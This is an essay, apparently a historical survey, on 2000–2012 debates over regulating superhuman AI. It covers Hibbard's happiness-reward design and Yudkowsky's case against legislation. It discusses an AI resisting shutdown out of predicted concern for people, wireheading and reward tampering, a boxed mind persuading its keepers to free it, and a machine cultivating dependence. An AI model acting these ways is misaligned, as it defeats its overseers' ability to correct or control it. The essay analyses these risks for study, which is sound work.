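# Early proposals to regulate AGI or have a guardian AI watch over it, 2000–2012

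## How superintelligence became a policy question around 2000

Between 2000 and 2012, a small number of researchers, programmers and essayists, most of whom knew one another by email, argued over what society should do about machines more intelligent than people. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate such machines and require them to value human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a nonprofit that planned to build a benevolent AI, trusted careful design far more than regulation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, later suggested an "AI nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would temporarily hold back more dangerous ones. They drew on ideas from statistics, science fiction and animal psychology, some of them decades old.

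### Machines that design machines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do intellectual work across most domains at about the human level or above. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could also keep accounts, read a contract and handle tasks its makers never thought of. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals in the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), credits the term to Mark Gubrud. Hibbard mostly used "intelligent machines" to mean much the same thing. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every domain.

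*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published by I. J. Good in 1965, contains the classic argument for expecting superintelligence soon after human-level AI. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later dispute is about that proviso. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would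 arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

His argument leaves open how fast the explosion would be, because that depends on whether each round of redesign is easier or harder than the last. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds fits inside four years. If each round instead takes twice as long as the one before, the fifth alone takes thirty-two years. Writers in this debate call a very quick rise from human-level to vastly superhuman AI a hard takeoff and a slow one a soft takeoff. The entry *AI takeoff* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, puts a hard takeoff at minutes, days or months. An older version on the LessWrong Wiki puts a soft takeoff at years or decades, perhaps because the machine has to wait for feedback from the real world. The speed matters for government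 because it affects whether society has time to react.

In this period, "singularity" meant the point at which smarter-than-human minds change the world faster than people can foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word that sense, though he traced the word itself to a remark John von Neumann made in the 1950s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He discussed law briefly and saw no hope in it. He wrote that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected little from confining the machine, because a mind that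 thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

### Reward, and how a learner can cheat

Hibbard's proposal and much of the criticism of it concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the behaviour that earns it the most reward, a numerical signal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might gain a point whenever a sensor in its intake registers dirt and lose a point whenever it hits the furniture. With no programmed route, the robot tries movements more or less at random, keeps a running estimate of how many points each movement earns in each part of the room, and makes the better-scoring movements more often, until it cleans well. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, described animals and people in similar terms. He wrote that learning needs values, which in humans are emotions,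 and that these values reinforce some behaviours and discourage others.

But the robot has learned to raise the count. If it happens to find that rattling its own sensor also raises the count, the same training will teach it to stop working and rattle the sensor. This is called wireheading, which means getting reward by tampering with its source or measurement instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

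The usual illustration is a discovery that the psychologist James Olds made in Donald Hebb's laboratory. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he let a rat with an electrode in its brain loose in an open enclosure and pressed a hand-held button to deliver a quarter-second of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, so Olds gave it more shocks there and none elsewhere. Later tests used a Skinner box, a cage in which the animal can press a bar to switch on the current itself. Olds and Peter Milner, then a graduate student in the laboratory, published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Some of the rats pressed the bar for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to the Macmillan textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical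 stimulation to the brain*, which takes the figures from a 1956 article by Olds.

A rat's reward normally comes with food, a mate or safety. The electrode delivered the reward without any of these, and the rats worked for the stimulation. The analogy to AI is limited because the experimenters implanted the wire and built the bar, so the rat only had to find it. A machine much cleverer than its designers might create such a shortcut itself.

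### Joy's article and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought worries of this kind to a general audience in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who expected people to merge with robots and come close to immortality. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people handing more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He thought Kaczynski's bombings murderous and criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning. Sotala and Yampolskiy later gave a slow slide into dependence as one of two main routes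 to catastrophe, alongside a sudden jump in the machines' number or intelligence.

Joy's own argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for him included AI. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, but he argued that the new technologies would need only knowledge, which small groups or even individuals could have, and that their products could copy themselves. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it would then be only a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

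Joy rejected two ways of avoiding the danger. Settling space would abandon most people, and the problem might follow the settlers. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, would be about as dangerous as what they guarded against. The remaining option was relinquishment, the decision not to develop a dangerous technology at all, which for Joy included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions banning biological and chemical weapons.

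If the precedent holds, it answers Vinge, because a great power declined to pursue a military advantage. But it is weaker than Joy made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and went on making biological weapons in secret. Joy did see that verifying compliance would be the hard part, though he thought the problem could be solved. Biological weapons have few civilian customers, while the technologies he feared were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to examine company laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and threaten trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues. He never specified which lines of AI research would have to stop.

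Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He accepted the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because it followed from the general trend towards smaller components and many separate projects were pursuing it. He added that a broad ban would deprive patients of treatments and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to the least responsible people.

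Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up selected lines of work and continue the rest. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own instructions for copying. Devices would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which could block the request. He also wanted regulatory oversight, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He was somewhat reassured by the example of computer viruses, whose damage he put at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

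This offers little comfort, because defences against viruses improved only as engineers survived thousands of attacks and learned from each, and people may not get a second try at a superintelligence. A larger gap is that all of Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment concern nanotechnology. An inspector could apply a rule such as "Do not build a machine that copies itself in the wild", but Kurzweil did not identify any feature that would make an AI design forbidden. Hibbard thought he had found such a feature in the values that a machine learns from.

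### The people and the mailing lists

Hibbard came to superintelligence from visualization, the field of turning scientific data into pictures, which he worked on at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He published his first statement on the subject as a column in a computer graphics magazine. It was prompted by Kurzweil's keynote at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2000, which was so popular that the organisers asked Kurzweil back the next day. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard, who had been thinking about the question since he took an AI course in 1969, thought that was too optimistic and allowed about 100 years.

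Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was first officially meant to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to want to benefit humans, and to still want this after rewriting itself. The institute thus set out to build the kind of AI that Hibbard wanted governments to control.

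Goertzel stood somewhere between the two. He was building his own AI systems, and from 2007 to 2010 he was also the institute's director of research. In *Radical Futurism for Newbies*, a reading list on his website, he summarizes one of his essays as arguing that a concerted effort on AGI could bring the singularity in less than a decade.

Much of the argument took place on two mailing lists. One, the AGI list, was for people who wanted to build such systems. The other, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened in February 2000. In a notice titled *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky warned newcomers that SL4 preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. SL4 grew out of an older list, the Extropians. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described that list's favourite subjects as including "anarchocapitalistic ethics", the idea that markets and private agreements can do the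 work of the state. People from that background were unlikely to welcome a regulator.

Very few people were involved in these discussions. According to its chat page around 2004, SL4 always had a dozen or more people in its chat room, and they overlapped considerably with those in the Extropians' room. In May 2004 the institute used its bulletin, Emerson (2004), *The SIAI Voice*, to ask major donors for $10,000 in matching funds towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The largest gift of the previous two months was $7,000, several supporters gave $10 a month, and the team that was to build the world's first AGI had two confirmed members. For that year's public campaign, the institute planned a website on the failings of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. Joy had more prestigious connections, and he raised his concerns twice at Aspen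 Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up, but these were also places to discuss policy, far removed from legislating.

### Hibbard's three choices

By 2003, long argument had left regulars on the SL4 mailing list with fixed positions. That May, Goertzel wrote to the list that the real division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one, in which regulation and careful peer review might be relevant. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which did not reassure him.

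Three days later, Hibbard (2003) replied in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He argued that society therefore had three broad choices: prohibit AI, which he took to be Joy's position; allow it without regulation, the position he ascribed to the Singularity Institute and most members of SL4; or allow and regulate it, as he advocated. He called a ban technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people want wealth without work and nobody can stop outlaws from building AIs as the technology matures. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, since frightened voters would demand action, and almost certainly unsafe. He considered regulation "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

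Hibbard's scheme simplifies the positions it sorts. Joy wrote of limiting dangerous technologies and was more hopeful about enforcing the limits than Hibbard acknowledged. Kurzweil wanted to give up some lines of work and have regulators watch the rest, so he belongs partly under the first choice and partly under the third. The point about outlaws also applies to regulation, because a group that can defy a ban on building AI can also defy an inspector. Regulation was Hibbard's own choice, but he thought that real machine intelligence was still decades off and that regulating it would be counter-productive for the moment. His list omits the option of having a machine do the policing, which Yudkowsky had sketched in 2001 and Goertzel would take up a decade later.

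## Bill Hibbard's machines rewarded by human happiness, 2001–2002

Hibbard wanted the law to require manufacturers to build machines whose rewards come from human happiness. He argued that such machines will learn to serve people and that a legislature can impose this requirement. He made the case in a 2001 column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, in a 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, and at full length in a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, published that October.

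The column condensed an early draft of the book, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), which Hibbard had put online. The finished book had 236 pages and cost $115, according to the publisher's notice that McCarty (2002) posted in *16.269 new Kluwer books*. In its last chapter, *Messages to the Future*, Hibbard described the book as a call to action, meant to inform people and stimulate debate, and the price was high for that purpose. He wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the column was mainly about the political problem and described the technical solution only informally. Neither the column nor the conference paper contains an equation, so the interpretation of the proposal depends a good deal on how one fills in the steps.

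### A mind that knows everyone

Hibbard expected superintelligence to develop in the computers that run the Internet. He relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, so the largest network pulls ahead of the rest. He inferred that one or a few very large minds would end up in close contact with everyone.

He also expected these minds to differ from people far more than people differ from one another. The highest recorded IQ is about 200, only twice the average, whereas Hibbard guessed that the largest computer of 2001 had 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. He proposed measuring a mind by how many people it can know well, which he put at about 200 for humans. A machine might know billions, and could follow in detail the social interactions that economists and sociologists can only estimate with statistics.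 Hibbard considered this the real threat, because it would let machines manipulate society "in ways humans can never understand". He thought people would understand such a machine about as well as pets understand their owners.

Hibbard's design requires the machine to care about each person separately. James Rogers, who saw a four-point summary of the book on the SL4 list in October 2002, doubted that a machine would have room for so much detail. He expected it to store most people as slight variations on a typical human. Hibbard replied that people think of one another in averages because human brains are limited, and that a machine could exceed those limits.

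### Trained motives instead of Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for intelligent machines, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, came from a 1942 story. They forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A robot must also obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself, unless this conflicts with the other two. Asimov later amended the laws to deal with conflicts between people.

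Hibbard thought that no amendment would be enough, because every law is ambiguous somewhere and somebody has to judge how it applies. A robot bound by the first law, for example, needs to know whether a surgeon's cut counts as an injury. Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" hunting for loopholes in its own rules. In the paper he added that letting the machines judge their own cases would leave no safeguard, while human judges would be overwhelmed, because only a much greater intelligence could follow the problems.

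Hibbard also argued from the record of expert systems, programs that follow a fixed set of hand-written rules. He thought such rules had not produced intelligence and would not produce good conduct, because the world is too complex for any fixed list. Judging is itself an intelligent behaviour, and he thought machines would have to learn it as people do, by reinforcement. Rogers called it nonsense to say that nobody can program intelligent behaviour. Hibbard granted that "cannot" was perhaps too absolute, but held that the claim was true in practice. Rogers did like the choice of reward, because he thought giving machines the drives of animals would be stupid and steering them from outside by something like human happiness would be much smarter.

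Hibbard used "emotion" to mean the values behind learning, a usage he took from the scientists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman. So when he wrote that machines must love all humans, he meant that human happiness would strengthen whatever machine behaviour had led to it.

The lawyer objection works well against rules added to a machine that has other aims. A sales robot built to maximize profit but ordered not to lie has a strong incentive to look for statements that mislead without being false, while one rewarded for its customers' happiness has less incentive to do so. But a reward also has to be defined, and that definition can have loopholes too. A robot vacuum that rattles its own dirt sensor to earn reward is exploiting one. Hibbard's change moves the loopholes from the wording of a law to the measurement of happiness, so it is an improvement only if happiness is measured well.

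### How the reward works

The design starts with a fairly simple machine that learns to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers might show it many recordings, tell it which people were happy, and adjust it until it is usually right about people it has never seen. Hibbard thought this "should not be difficult".

The engineers then build the recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its innate emotion. For example, if the recogniser scores people from −10 for misery to +10 for delight, and a joke raises the listener's score from 2 to 5, the machine becomes more likely to tell jokes of that kind. If the score falls, it becomes less likely to. Hibbard wanted the emotion hard-wired, so that experience would change the machine's behaviour but not what it was rewarded for. The more intelligent machine therefore depends on the simpler one to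 recognise happiness. Yudkowsky later criticised this dependence in *Magical Categories*, arguing that such a machine might fill space with tiny smiling faces.

With only these two parts, the machine would pursue immediate happiness. For example, a man might ask it whether to have a knee operation that would make him three points less happy for two weeks and then one point happier for fifty weeks, a net gain of 44 over the year. A machine rewarded for how happy his face looks this week will learn to advise against surgery. Hibbard therefore wanted machines to learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and to be rewarded according to those predictions. He suggested doing the same with measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth.

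Prediction also helps with the temporal credit assignment problem, a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning. By the time the man walks without pain, the machine has given him hundreds of other pieces of advice, and it cannot easily identify which one led to his recovery. Hibbard's solution was a simulator. The machine simulates the year once with the operation and once without, which brings the advice and its outcome close enough together for the machine to connect them. He believed that consciousness serves this purpose in humans, as when a chess player learns from imagined moves.

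Hibbard expected a great deal from the simulator. In December 2002 a critic on SL4 objected that a safe design has to stay stable even when the machine can rewrite itself completely. Hibbard replied that the critic might be assuming a learner without a simulation model. He presumably meant that a machine would leave its values alone if it could foresee the misery that changing them would cause.

However, if a machine's own forecast supplies its reward, it can get as much reward from an overly optimistic forecast as from actually making people happy. Hibbard expected machines to keep improving their simulations, because accurate ones would make them better at achieving happiness. This seems right as long as the forecasts are continually corrected using people's real facial expressions, but he did not specify in either the column or the paper how much weight a forecast should have relative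 to the actual outcome.

### Averages, mothers and egos

Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single figure such as average human happiness, since this might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. If eight out of ten people score 9 out of 10 for happiness and the other two score 1, the average is (8 × 9 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 7.4. If the two unhappy people die, the average rises to 9. Raising both their scores to 5 instead would bring it only to 8.2. To match the result of killing them, the machine would have to make them as happy as everyone else.

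Simple changes to the rule do not solve the problem. If the machine adds up happiness instead of averaging it, the two deaths lower the total slightly, from 74 to 72. But Hibbard wanted unhappiness to count as negative reinforcement, and if the two people are at −5 each, the total is 62, which their deaths would raise to 72. A rule based only on the worst-off person's happiness does no better, because the two deaths would raise the lowest score from 1 to 9.

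Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children. A mother values each child, puts her energy where it is needed, and would not consider herself better off for losing the unhappy ones. For a machine, this would mean treating a death as worse than any unhappiness it ends, and giving a miserable person more attention than a contented one. Hibbard offered no formula for either, but a machine that chooses between actions has to rank them, which requires weighing one person's happiness against another's.

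Hibbard's first machines would learn most of what they knew, including how to balance conflicts of interest between people, from human teachers they would want to please. He asked that the teachers be sane and have good will towards others. This gives a lot of power to whoever picks the teachers, which Hibbard does not discuss in the paper.

Hibbard noticed a limit to the comparison with a mother. Love usually includes wanting to be with the loved one, but people might want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want its company, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. This looks like one of the weaker parts of the design, because a machine that understands everyone and is rewarded whenever they want its company has a motive to make them heavily dependent on it.

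Hibbard's strictest requirement was that machines have "no ego", meaning no values in their own interests. He argued that people would be unable to follow a machine's thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs. By 2002 he had qualified this, accepting that machines would inevitably come to value some things in their own interests, such as better simulations, as a means of serving people. He considered these values safe because they derive from human interests and remain subordinate to them.

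That conclusion does not follow, because even an unselfish machine could have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it predicts that they will be less happy without it, it would resist out of concern for them. The machine and its owners may disagree about what will make people happy.

Hibbard also asked what people would owe such a machine. He noted that the misery in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* begins when the maker abandons his creature. He argued that humans must accept responsibility for the machines' happiness, since the machines could not safely pursue it themselves. He hoped that the machines' compassion and lack of ego would partly solve the problem, because the Dalai Lama teaches that these qualities lead to happiness.

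### Love as a product safety rule

Hibbard expected voters to reject a ban on intelligent machines but accept a rule about how to build them. He argued that people like safety regulations on cars and household chemicals because the regulations make those products serve them better, and that they would like a legal requirement that intelligent machines love all humans for the same reason.

He expected resistance from the organisations rich enough to build the machines. Corporations would want machines that maximise profit and governments would want machines effective in war, and neither aim is compatible with love for all humans. He argued that companies could still attract plenty of customers with machines that weren't ruthless, and that the car and chemical industries had stayed profitable under regulation. He wanted an early ban on intelligent weapons, modelled on the ban on biological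 weapons, which he thought had been reasonably successful. The armed forces could still use loving machines for management, medical care and humanitarian aid. He also hoped that a debate about weapons would draw attention to the values of commercial machines.

In the book's chapter on politics, *Public Education and Control* (2002), Hibbard wrote that machines would serve the happiness of all humans only if the public understood the issues and asserted control over the machines' design. Campaigns for safer products normally begin after people have been hurt, but he thought this one had to begin before any accidents, because a superintelligent machine could dominate the debate over its own regulation.

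The comparison with product safety is attractive, and it gives inspectors something to look for, which Kurzweil's plan did not. It also answers part of the objection to Asimov's laws, since Hibbard's law binds the manufacturer, and a human court can ask what reward a company built into its machine. But the court would also need to know whether the recogniser detects happiness and what the machine has learned from it, and product-safety tests such as crash tests don't measure either.

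The analogy also makes the rule seem more popular than it would be. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, but a machine that loves all humans will sometimes put a stranger's needs ahead of its owner's. A buyer who wants help in a lawsuit or a salary negotiation may prefer a machine that does not. In this respect the rule is more like a limit on exhaust fumes than a seat belt requirement. Hibbard turned the principle into a draft regulation in May 2003.

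### A condition for people who want to become superintelligent

Kurzweil had described, in his SIGGRAPH keynote, swarms of tiny robots that travel through the brain's blood vessels and connect its neurons to outside machines. Hibbard expected such connections to let people expand or copy their minds into artificial brains. He thought most people would eventually want this because it offered greater intelligence and an indefinite lifespan.

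The prospect of people moving their minds into machines worried Hibbard because humans, unlike the machines he had in mind, are selfish. People today have roughly equal intelligence, but those who moved into machines would be more intelligent than anyone who stayed in a human body and would have power over them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined a society that bans such "Exes", or ex-humans, from Earth and leaves them to compete in space. Hibbard thought the ban would ultimately be impossible to enforce.

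He proposed instead that a human mind could move into a machine only if the machine had the same hard-wired love for all humans, whether or not they had migrated. The mind would bring its selfish and hostile emotions with it, but constant negative reinforcement would make it unlearn them. One of Hibbard's slides, *Public Policy About Mind Migration*, describes the result as a permanent conversion to a person's positive moments. He hoped society would make this condition part of the social contract, and he later made the idea of a contract more prominent in his proposal.

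Voters are much harder to persuade to accept this bargain than the rule for machines, because it changes their own characters instead of giving them better servants. Hibbard conceded that human minds would not be themselves without their selfish and negative emotions. The people who most want power over others have the most reason to refuse. If society cannot keep Exes off the Earth, it is unclear how it would stop someone from moving into a machine without the hard-wired love.

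Hibbard was even more alarmed by genetic engineering, which he called the greatest danger facing humanity. He thought scientists would probably learn to breed more intelligent humans before they could build superintelligent machines, and that raising people's intelligence genetically would be much easier than replacing their self-interest with concern for everyone else. He wrote that a class of people with IQs in the thousands would not see ordinary humans as much different from animals.

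## The dispute over government regulation, 2001–2005

Hibbard wanted legislators to decide what intelligent machines should value. Sixteen months before Hibbard's book came out, Yudkowsky (2001) had argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that such a law would do more harm than good. The document was the Singularity Institute's main account of how to build a benevolent AI, but Yudkowsky did not want Congress to enact even the design he recommended in it.

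### Yudkowsky's case against a law

Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to choose the rules that sounded safest. Whenever people suggested to him that a feature of an AI's design should be compulsory, it was one they called "unbreakable", "absolute" or something similar. He thought such words comforted people whether or not the feature worked. His own design had less obvious appeal, because the machine would treat what its programmers told it about right and wrong as possibly mistaken evidence, and would rewrite itself as it learned more. He expected a committee to see nearly all of this as loopholes. If the committee closed them, the machine would be unable to correct its programmers' errors.

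Yudkowsky also did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could apply objectively. The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check for that fairly easily. But Yudkowsky thought a safe AI also needed programmers who had not fooled themselves while explaining their morals to it, which is much harder to inspect. He compared the problem to a law requiring modular code, which is built from self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't.

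A law can be useful without guaranteeing safety. Building codes do not guarantee that a house will survive an earthquake, but they improve its chances, and most people think that is worth the trouble. The lack of a guarantee is a more serious objection if compliance is no evidence of safety, because a worthless certificate might make builders less careful.

Yudkowsky had little more faith in a review board of eminent scientists. He granted that a board could do some good even if it only knew more than the worst of the leading projects, which it could then correct. But it would also impose its ideas on projects that understood the problem better than it did. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects, because he expected them to have the brightest researchers, who he thought were most likely to get safety right.

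By his own reasoning, this protection weakens with time. Elsewhere in the document he argued that the more computing power people have, the less genius they need to build an AI, until "any good hacker" may be able to do it. Making the AI Friendly stays as hard as before. The brightest researchers therefore have a secure lead only while computers are barely powerful enough for AI. Later, more projects would be near the front, some of them less competent, and he thought a review board could help then. He concluded that someone should build a Friendly AI soon after the hardware allowed it.

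He expected to keep improving his theory, and his remaining worry was that official backing for any one theory would replace open scientific argument with political influence. He wanted researchers to put informal pressure on one another instead, because they could judge a project as a whole rather than just check it against a list of features.

### Why he thought a ban impossible

Yudkowsky, who supported an international treaty two decades later, was even more dismissive of relinquishment in 2001. He argued that a ban on human cloning can succeed if cloning stays rare, but a ban on AI has to stop everyone from building it even once, because a single superintelligence could change the world. Joy had written that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He thought that at most the United States and most other countries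 would adopt a ban. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of uncooperative nations, then small factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He thought a failed ban would be worse than none. It would stop researchers from publishing on Friendly AI, drive projects out of sight and give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He attributed the appeal of bans to a reluctance to accept any risk. People might reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 per cent chance of leaving it at 90 per cent, even though the second plan's total risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 90).

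The arithmetic is right, but it starts from the assumptions that a ban would nearly always fail and that failure would be disastrous. If a ban worked half the time and left a 30 per cent risk when it failed, the total risk would be only 15 per cent, and the ban would be the better choice. Yudkowsky gave reasons for pessimism about both the chance of failure and the risk that would follow, but he estimated neither. His case also depends on nobody being able to control who gets powerful computers.

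His alternative was "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one wants to arrive first. He argued that each donor or researcher who joins a Friendly AI project helps at once, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough political power to pass one. This argument also served the Singularity Institute's interest in attracting support.

### Hibbard on who pays for the machine

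On 9 May 2003, Hibbard sent the AGI and SL4 mailing lists his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003), in which he argued that the institute had made a fundamental error by neglecting politics. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark about the brightest researchers and answered that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals".

His main argument was that whoever owned the computers running an AI would choose its values, rather than the researchers. Individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would get these ideas by reading about them, buying them or hiring the people who had them. A government might seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The dangerous machines would run on $5 billion computers, not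 on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies that owned such computers would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. The movement would have to win regulation and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He expected people working towards the singularity to resist, and cited the reaction on SL4 to testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee.

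Hibbard also thought the institute's guidelines would be easy to abuse, because they used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strictly defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness made this worse, because only a machine that already knew most people very well could work out what it required. Until a machine knew people that well, its programmers would choose what it learned to value, and he thought their employers would tell them what to choose.

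Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that the theory was incomplete, but said he had never meant the guidelines to compel anyone. He said he would be astonished if he could get even wholehearted cooperators to understand the method, and he saw no chance of forcing it on someone who opposed it. He accepted that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because people who did not understand intelligence might use them to build an AI by brute force.

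He thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong danger. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and "the problem is people doing it by accident". A company that tried to build a machine devoted to profit would not end up ruling the world, he argued, because anyone who understood the task so crudely would lose control of the machine. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give a machine chosen values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, so there was "nothing to fight over".

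Knowing how to build a fair machine does not give anyone a reason to build one, and in the twentieth century very able physicists knowingly built weapons for their own side. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who deeply understood the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, could find a way to cooperate in almost any situation. Even if that is true of the researchers, Hibbard's argument was about their employers. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price", which could reassure people only about him.

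### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all. Hibbard went through them on 11 May and denied making several of them. Regulation could help even under weaker assumptions than most of those Yudkowsky listed.

1. *AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.* Hibbard objected to "short-term", since he considered foresight a key part of intelligence. A rule about values does require that the builder's choices affect what the machine ends up doing. If they don't, reforming the builder's motives is useless and only a rule against building the machine can help.

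2. *An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory.* Hibbard replied that power depends on algorithms as well, and that nobody had kept an important algorithm secret for long. For inspectors, it is enough that a dangerous project needs noticeable amounts of hardware, money or staff. They do not need everyone to have the same theory, and would find one leading project easier to watch than fifty.

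3. *There is no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI.* Hibbard asked where this had come from, since his book discussed how AIs would evolve. Regulation can cope with a hard takeoff if the rule is already in force and inspectors examine the machine before anyone switches it on. It cannot cope if lawmakers wait to see the danger first.

4. *Giving an AI a morality is easy, and the solutions are reliable and comprehensible.* Hibbard said he had never called it easy. Regulators could still do some good if they could recognise a few designs as dangerous. Yudkowsky believed that he could do this himself. Later that month he wrote that if he went in for regulations he would prohibit Hibbard's own reinforcement design, which he considered "invariably fatal".

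5. *Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.* Hibbard compared AI with nuclear power, where the public expects officials to check designs and operation. He added that Americans had doubted the safety of nuclear energy and had decided democratically to stop building new plants. Regulators would not need to understand every design if they could refuse those whose builders failed to prove them safe. But if nobody can prove a design safe, this amounts to a ban, which Hibbard thought impossible for AI.

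6. *Builders and society disagree about some feature of the machine that officials can understand, and settling the disagreement is worth more than the builders' greater competence.* Hibbard said that machines built for profit might enrich their owners at everyone else's expense and that machines built for military victory might kill many people. For regulation to help, it has to prevent more harm of this kind than it causes by getting in the way of competent builders.

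The sixth point depends heavily on the risk of accidents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an unregulated company has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal accident and that, if it avoids one, there is a 40 per cent chance that its machine serves only the owners. The chance of a bad outcome is 10 + (90 × 0.4), or 46 per cent. If clumsy regulation doubles the accident risk to 20 per cent but cuts the chance that the machine serves only the owners to 10 per cent, the total falls to 28 per cent. But if the accident risk is 80 per cent without regulation and 90 per cent with it, the totals are 88 and 91 per cent, so regulation makes the outcome slightly worse. Yudkowsky thought that almost anyone who tried would fail, so he had good reason to care mainly about competence.

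These calculations also treat extinction and rule by a small elite as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is more than about three times as bad as elite rule would reject the regulation in the first case too.

### Whether there would be time

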